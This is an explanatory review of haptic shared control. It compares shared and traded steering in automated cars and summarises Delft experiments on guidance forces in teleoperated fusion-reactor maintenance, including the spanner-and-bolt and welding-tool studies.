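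The guided drivers steered clear of the vehicle earlier and with gentler sideways acceleration, but they passed closer to it. Van Dintel suspects the guidance caused this, because it always planned a four-second lane change, and a driver who took two seconds to respond to a five-second warning had only three left. Drivers collided with the vehicle once in 300 shared takeovers and four times in 300 traded ones, too few collisions to show which method was safer. A logging error also gave drivers five seconds instead of seven in 45 of the 150 less urgent traded takeovers, and van Dintel reclassified these as urgent. The published article, *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), reports that sharing improved safety and performance, which is generous because some safety margins improved while others got worse.

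Petermeijer, Abbink and others moved the comparison to a test track, using the same control algorithm for both traded and shared control. The car's planned path ran uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with shared control could correct the path while the automation stayed on, but they felt the wheel push back. Drivers preferred shared control, but it is hard to say how strongly, because the debate article describes the experiment in only a few sentences and gives no figures.

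### What each side says about ordinary driving

De Winter thinks that sharing control achieves too little to justify keeping people at the wheel. In the experiment by Melman and colleagues, guidance brought the car 1.3 centimetres closer to the lane centre on average, and automation is better than people at keeping to a lane anyway. Abbink agrees that accuracy is not the main benefit. He wants a driver who is already steering when the automation reaches its limits, and who understands it well enough to notice when it does.

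De Winter doubts that drivers learn much about the automation through the wheel, because the forces can be too small to feel when the car is close to the planned path or the driver's grip is loose. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which guides the steering wheel, needs status lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on it. Petermeijer adds that drivers may hold the wheel while thinking about something else. He finds it plausible that physical involvement keeps people attentive, but says there is little evidence that it does.

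The evidence on skill is no better. In the debate, Abbink says only that drivers who keep steering can be expected to lose less of it. De Winter cites research on motor learning in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. He suggests that shared control might even be worse than traded control in the long run, because drivers would keep switching between cars whose steering feels different, but this is as speculative as Abbink's view. It is also unclear how much skill people lose when they stop steering altogether. In a laboratory experiment from 1958, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver who has five seconds to take over would not have time to recover in this way.

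They also disagree about annoyance, which matters because drivers who switch a system off don't benefit from it. De Winter cites research on cars already on the market, where drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping was uncomfortable. Abbink replies that a controller can learn from a driver's corrections and so cause fewer conflicts. De Winter answers that no system can predict intentions perfectly, so some conflicts will remain. Petermeijer thinks Abbink overlooks this problem, but notes that traded control has a similar one, since a driver who disagrees with the automation has to switch it off.

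Both sides cite crash statistics that are weaker evidence than they appear. Abbink mentions that American carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technology between July 2021 and May 2022, but without the distance those cars travelled, readers cannot tell whether they were more dangerous than other cars. De Winter cites 1.35 million road deaths a year, most of which he blames on human error, and concludes that people have a moral duty to hand over driving wherever machines can do it. Petermeijer objects that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so crashes will be counted as the driver's fault whenever the car works as designed.

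### When to share and when to trade

Petermeijer suggests that Abbink and de Winter disagree mainly because they have different kinds of road in mind. On a simple road, such as a motorway, automation can detect problems early enough to warn the driver, so trading works well. Mercedes-Benz's system, for example, lets drivers look away on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gives them ten seconds to take over. On more complicated roads, nobody can guarantee ten seconds' warning, and Petermeijer prefers sharing because the driver can correct a mistake immediately. In the busiest city centres, he expects that even shared control will be inadequate and the driver will have to steer alone. He presents this as a hypothesis and expects trading to suit more roads as automation improves.

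Abbink thinks drivers should share control with the automation as long as they must be ready to intervene at any time and are held responsible when it fails. Once a system is reliable enough for its maker to accept responsibility, he agrees that trading control is best. This concedes a good deal to de Winter, who had pointed out that Mercedes-Benz was already letting drivers read the news. It also explains why Abbink is unimpressed by the success of aircraft autopilots. Airline pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have more time to react, while car makers sell similar systems to people without that training.

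Abbink's description of driverless cars is now out of date. In 2022, he wrote that they operated in the less congested parts of some major cities, and that outside designated areas they were safe only because test drivers caught their mistakes. By 2025, Waymo was selling rides with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. These services show that automation can handle city streets that Petermeijer's scheme would have left to people. They do not refute Abbink's argument for sharing control, which applies only when the person in the car has a duty to intervene, because Waymo's passengers have no such duty. They are also not examples of traded control between a car and its driver, since the car never asks a passenger to take over.

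Abbink's rule still applies to any car whose owner must supervise it. But whether the owner is responsible is only a rough guide to how reliable the car is. A cautious manufacturer might refuse liability for a car that drives better than its owner, and the owner would then have to keep steering under Abbink's rule.

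## Guiding an operator's hand in remote manipulation

In teleoperation, an operator moves a hand-held device and a robot somewhere else copies the movement. The operator watches the robot through cameras and, on better systems, also feels what it touches, because motors in the device reproduce the contact forces. Transparency is how faithfully those forces reach the operator's hand. With perfect transparency, working through the robot would feel like holding the tool. Real systems fall well short because the machinery and software between hand and tool distort the forces.

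Much of the Delft work on teleoperation was aimed at ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Radiation and toxic dust will keep people out of the reactor, so robots must maintain it, and it can't run during maintenance. Many of the maintenance tasks are too unpredictable to automate, so people operate the robots remotely. In the Delft lecture *Haptic Tele-operation Applications*, Boessenkool (2014) calls better transparency the "evolutionary" approach to helping these operators and guidance forces the "revolutionary" one.

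The closest existing work to ITER's maintenance was at JET, an older fusion device in England. Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Task Analysis of Human-in-the-Loop Tele-Operated Maintenance*, examined JET's logs for the installation of 50 wall tiles. Each tile took between 11 and 63 minutes. The most experienced operator averaged 18.9 minutes per tile, and one with two months' experience averaged 38.7. If every tile had taken as little time as the fastest, the total of 21 hours would have fallen by 57%.

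No form of guidance could save all of that time. In one case it took more than an hour to discover that a leftover piece of weld, out of the cameras' view, was blocking a tile. Guidance computed from a drawing of the vessel would have kept steering the tile into the weld. JET's three operators also rated possible improvements, giving better views an average score of 2.3 and guiding forces 1.3. Better force feedback averaged only 0.3, because they found the existing feedback good enough.

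### A spanner, a bolt and four kinds of movement

To compare the two approaches directly, Boessenkool, Abbink and colleagues (2013), in *A Task-Specific Analysis of the Benefit of Haptic Shared Control During Telemanipulation*, had nine men who had never used a remote robot fit a spanner onto a bolt and turn it. They chose the task because it contains four types of movement that recur in this kind of maintenance, and they designed different guidance for each:

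- *Free movement*, in which the tool touches nothing. A virtual spring pulls the hand towards a planned path.
- *Making contact*. Artificial damping, a resistance that grows with speed, slows the tool just before it hits the bolt.
- *Constrained sliding*, in which the surroundings leave the tool only one direction to go, as when a spanner slides over a bolt head. The controller turns the spanner to the right angle and draws it on with a force of 1.5 newtons over the last half centimetre.
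- *Constrained rotation*, such as turning the bolt. The guidance keeps the spanner centred on the bolt and leaves the turning to the operator.

As in Abbink's cars, the spring for free movement responds to the predicted distance from the path, but it looks only 0.1 seconds ahead:

force = −120 N/m · predicted error

A predicted error of one centimetre produces a force of 1.2 newtons. The force acts only perpendicular to the path, so the operator still decides how fast to move along it, and a device nobody is holding stays still.

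The nine men did the task at three levels of transparency, with and without guidance. At the highest level they turned the bolt directly, with a spanner mounted on the hand-held device. At the middle level they worked through the robot with force feedback, and at the lowest they used the robot without it. They always watched through a tilted camera and were told to work as fast as possible.

| Transparency | Extra time without guidance, compared with direct work | Time saved by guidance | Workload without guidance (0–100) | Change in workload with guidance |
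|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 1.43 s | 52 | −28% |
| Robot with force feedback | 1.71 s | 2.17 s | 52 | −18% (not significant) |
| Robot without force feedback | 3.5 s | 3.43 s | 64 | −39% |

In a preliminary study, haptic guidance reduced task time by 20 to 32%, about as much as losing all force feedback increased it. Men who had guidance but could feel nothing of the bolt they were turning were not significantly slower than men who turned it directly without guidance. Guidance also reduced control activity, measured by how often the hand reversed direction, at all three levels of transparency. Transparency itself had no significant effect on control activity.

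The evidence on mental workload is weaker than Boessenkool and colleagues suggest in their abstract. They state that guidance improved workload at all three levels, but the 18% fall with force feedback, the condition most like the work at JET, was not statistically significant. With nine participants, the study could easily have missed a real fall of this size, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence of no effect.

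Free movement and constrained sliding became faster at every level of transparency, and in free movement the men strayed 38 to 56% less from the path. Without force feedback, making contact did not become significantly faster, and rotation became faster only in direct work. Contact forces stayed about the same, so the men did not speed up by hitting things harder.

In 9 to 14% of trials, the operator and the guidance pushed against each other because one was heading for the next part of the path while the other was still on the previous part. The men noticed and resolved these conflicts quickly. The conflicts arose even though the experimenters had fixed the targets in advance and shown everyone the path. In real maintenance, a controller would often have to predict what the operator wants to do next.

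The controller also had the exact position of the bolt. This raises Roseborough's dilemma again, since a robot with that information might as well do the job alone. Boessenkool and colleagues reply that automation needs exact, complete information and an accurate robot, while a person can make up for errors in both.

### When the path is in the wrong place

Jeroen van Oosterhout (2012) tested that reply in his master's thesis, *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*. At ITER, the machine that carries a nine-tonne piece of the reactor can sag 80 millimetres from the position a rigid model predicts, and even a model that corrects for bending in real time can be off by about 5 millimetres. He therefore deliberately displaced the guidance. Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2015) analysed the same experiment further in *Haptic Shared Control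 in Tele-Manipulation*.

Fourteen people used a hand-held device to insert a virtual welding tool into a tube 30 millimetres wide, with 0.1 millimetres of clearance. The guidance path was either correct or 7.5 or 17.5 millimetres too high or too low. The only camera looked straight down, so nobody could see the error. With a spring of 300 N/m, a tool that is correctly in the tube feels a steady pull towards the wrong place:

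300 N/m · 0.0075 m = 2.25 N

300 N/m · 0.0175 m = 5.25 N

Those pulls roughly equal the weight of 230 and 535 grams. An operator can resist them, but they matter because the tool fits so tightly. The table gives the average time for the whole task.

| Guidance path | Good force feedback | Poor force feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Correct | 10.9 s | 13.2 s |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 s | 12.5 s |
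| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 s* | 15.4 s* |
| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 s* | 17.2 s* |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 s | 23.1 s* |

*Not significantly different from no guidance.

With good force feedback, correct guidance cut task time by 31%. Guidance along a path 17.5 millimetres too low made the task take 24% longer than no guidance at all. *Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies* (2013), which covers the same kind of task, reports that guidance still helps when it is 7.5 millimetres off. In the thesis, guidance with that error clearly helps only when the path is too high.

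Nearly all the harm came from constrained sliding, where the tool can jam. If a close-fitting tool tilts slightly, it presses against opposite sides of the tube, and pushing harder increases the friction that holds it. The operator gripped the tool below its centreline, so pushing it forward already tended to tip its handle end down. Guidance that pulled the handle down made this tilt worse, while guidance that pulled it up counteracted it. With good force feedback, insertion took 3.0 seconds with correct guidance, 5.1 seconds without guidance and 10.2 seconds when the guidance path was 17.5 millimetres too low. The difference between high and low guidance errors would probably be smaller for a tool gripped in line with the tube.

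The errors did much less harm in the other movements. In free movement, a displaced path hardly mattered because there was nothing to hit. Making contact took 5.8 seconds without guidance and 3.4 to 4.5 seconds with it, whatever the error, as long as the force feedback was good. Guidance is useful here because operators lose a lot of time making contact. Boessenkool, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2018), in *A Task Analysis Approach to Quantify Bottlenecks in Task Completion Time*, had five people do six simulated maintenance jobs and found the most room for improvement in complicated contacts and in getting the tool to the right angle.

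Van Oosterhout and colleagues found no evidence that better transparency helped operators notice wrong guidance, even though it should let them feel the tube more clearly. They suggest that people struggle to separate the contact force from the guidance force because they feel both through the same hand. People whose tool had jammed seemed confused about what was happening. This is a problem for Abbink's argument that people can learn what the automation is doing from a force on the control interface, because an operator who feels a downward push can't tell from the push alone whether it comes from the tube or the controller.

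Guidance also did not significantly reduce mental workload. When the force feedback was poor, eight of the 14 people rated their workload higher with guidance. However, they gave one rating for correct and displaced guidance together, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of correct guidance.

### Resting on the guidance

In a pilot study for this experiment, several operators moved the tool along a steady line just below the guidance path because they let the virtual spring carry about half the weight of their arm. Van Oosterhout added an upward force of up to 9 newtons that acted whenever the tool sank below the path, so that operators resting their arms would not shift the intended errors.

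This correction complicates the comparison between high and low paths. When the path was too high, a tool in the tube was below it, so the extra force also acted and could exceed the spring's 2.25 or 5.25 newtons. Van Oosterhout and colleagues think this extra force may have caused some of the jamming in those trials.

The pilot also led van Oosterhout to drop two features of the spanner experiment. Damping near contact made guidance errors harder to notice, and looking ahead brought no benefit and risked making the controller unstable when transparency was low. Guidance that works well with an accurate model may therefore need changes before it is safe to use with an inaccurate one. Van Oosterhout and colleagues suggest making the spring softer when the model is less accurate, but this would require a reliable estimate of the controller's error.

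### Moving the path to suit the operator

Even a path that leads to the right place may not be the one an operator would choose. De Jonge (2012), in the master's thesis *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, let the path change with practice. Twelve people moved a dot round a walled course, 20 laps at a time. Wherever a person had strayed at least 2.5 millimetres from the path, the computer moved that part of the path a fifth of the way towards where the hand had gone:

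new path = 0.2 · hand position + 0.8 · old path

The computer never moved the path closer than 2.5 millimetres to a wall, and it applied changes only between laps so that the guidance would not seem to move away from the hand. "Hand position" here means the hand's predicted position 0.1 seconds ahead.

Adaptation cut the average guidance force by 32% when the path began as the centreline of the course, and by 35% when it began as the person's own average unguided path. People also rated the adapting guidance as less of a hindrance, but it did not make them faster, reduce their errors or lower their workload.

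The lower force is partly to be expected, because moving the path towards the hand weakens the spring's pull unless the person starts taking a different line. The experiment also showed that people's movements became consistent enough for the path to catch up with them.

Without adaptation, guidance along a person's own path produced no less force than guidance along the centreline. Guidance cut lap times by about 40%, and people take corners differently when they move faster, so a path recorded without guidance soon stopped matching the one they took. In the published article *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) report that individual paths did reduce conflicts, though not completely, and they prefer adaptation for repetitive work.

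### Beyond the laboratory bench

Of these experiments, only Boessenkool's used a real robot to turn a real bolt, and that robot moved in a single plane. Van Oosterhout simulated the robot, and de Jonge used no robot.

Research on guidance continues. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) links a hand-held force-feedback device to a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, and cites the spanner and welding-tool experiments. *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* (2026) compares forms of guidance in a user study, so the choice between them is still open.

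*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) describes a system for steering tiny magnetic robots through vessels. As in Abbink's work at Delft, a spring pulls the operator's hand towards a reference path. Its force fades as the automation takes more authority, whereas Abbink's spring gets stiffer.

Abbink has also worked on the operator's physical comfort in teleoperation, co-writing *Addressing Operator Physical Ergonomics in Teleoperation with Multi-Modal Dynamic Workspace Re-Indexing* with Exterkate, Mol and colleagues (2025).

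The wider field has developed many new methods but has seldom tested them for long. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024, defining shared control broadly enough to include taking turns. People used haptic devices in 44 of the papers, and 14 relied mainly on virtual fixtures. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten. Most experiments took place in carefully controlled surroundings and lasted less than an hour, whereas JET's most experienced operator had spent 33 months on maintenance shutdowns.
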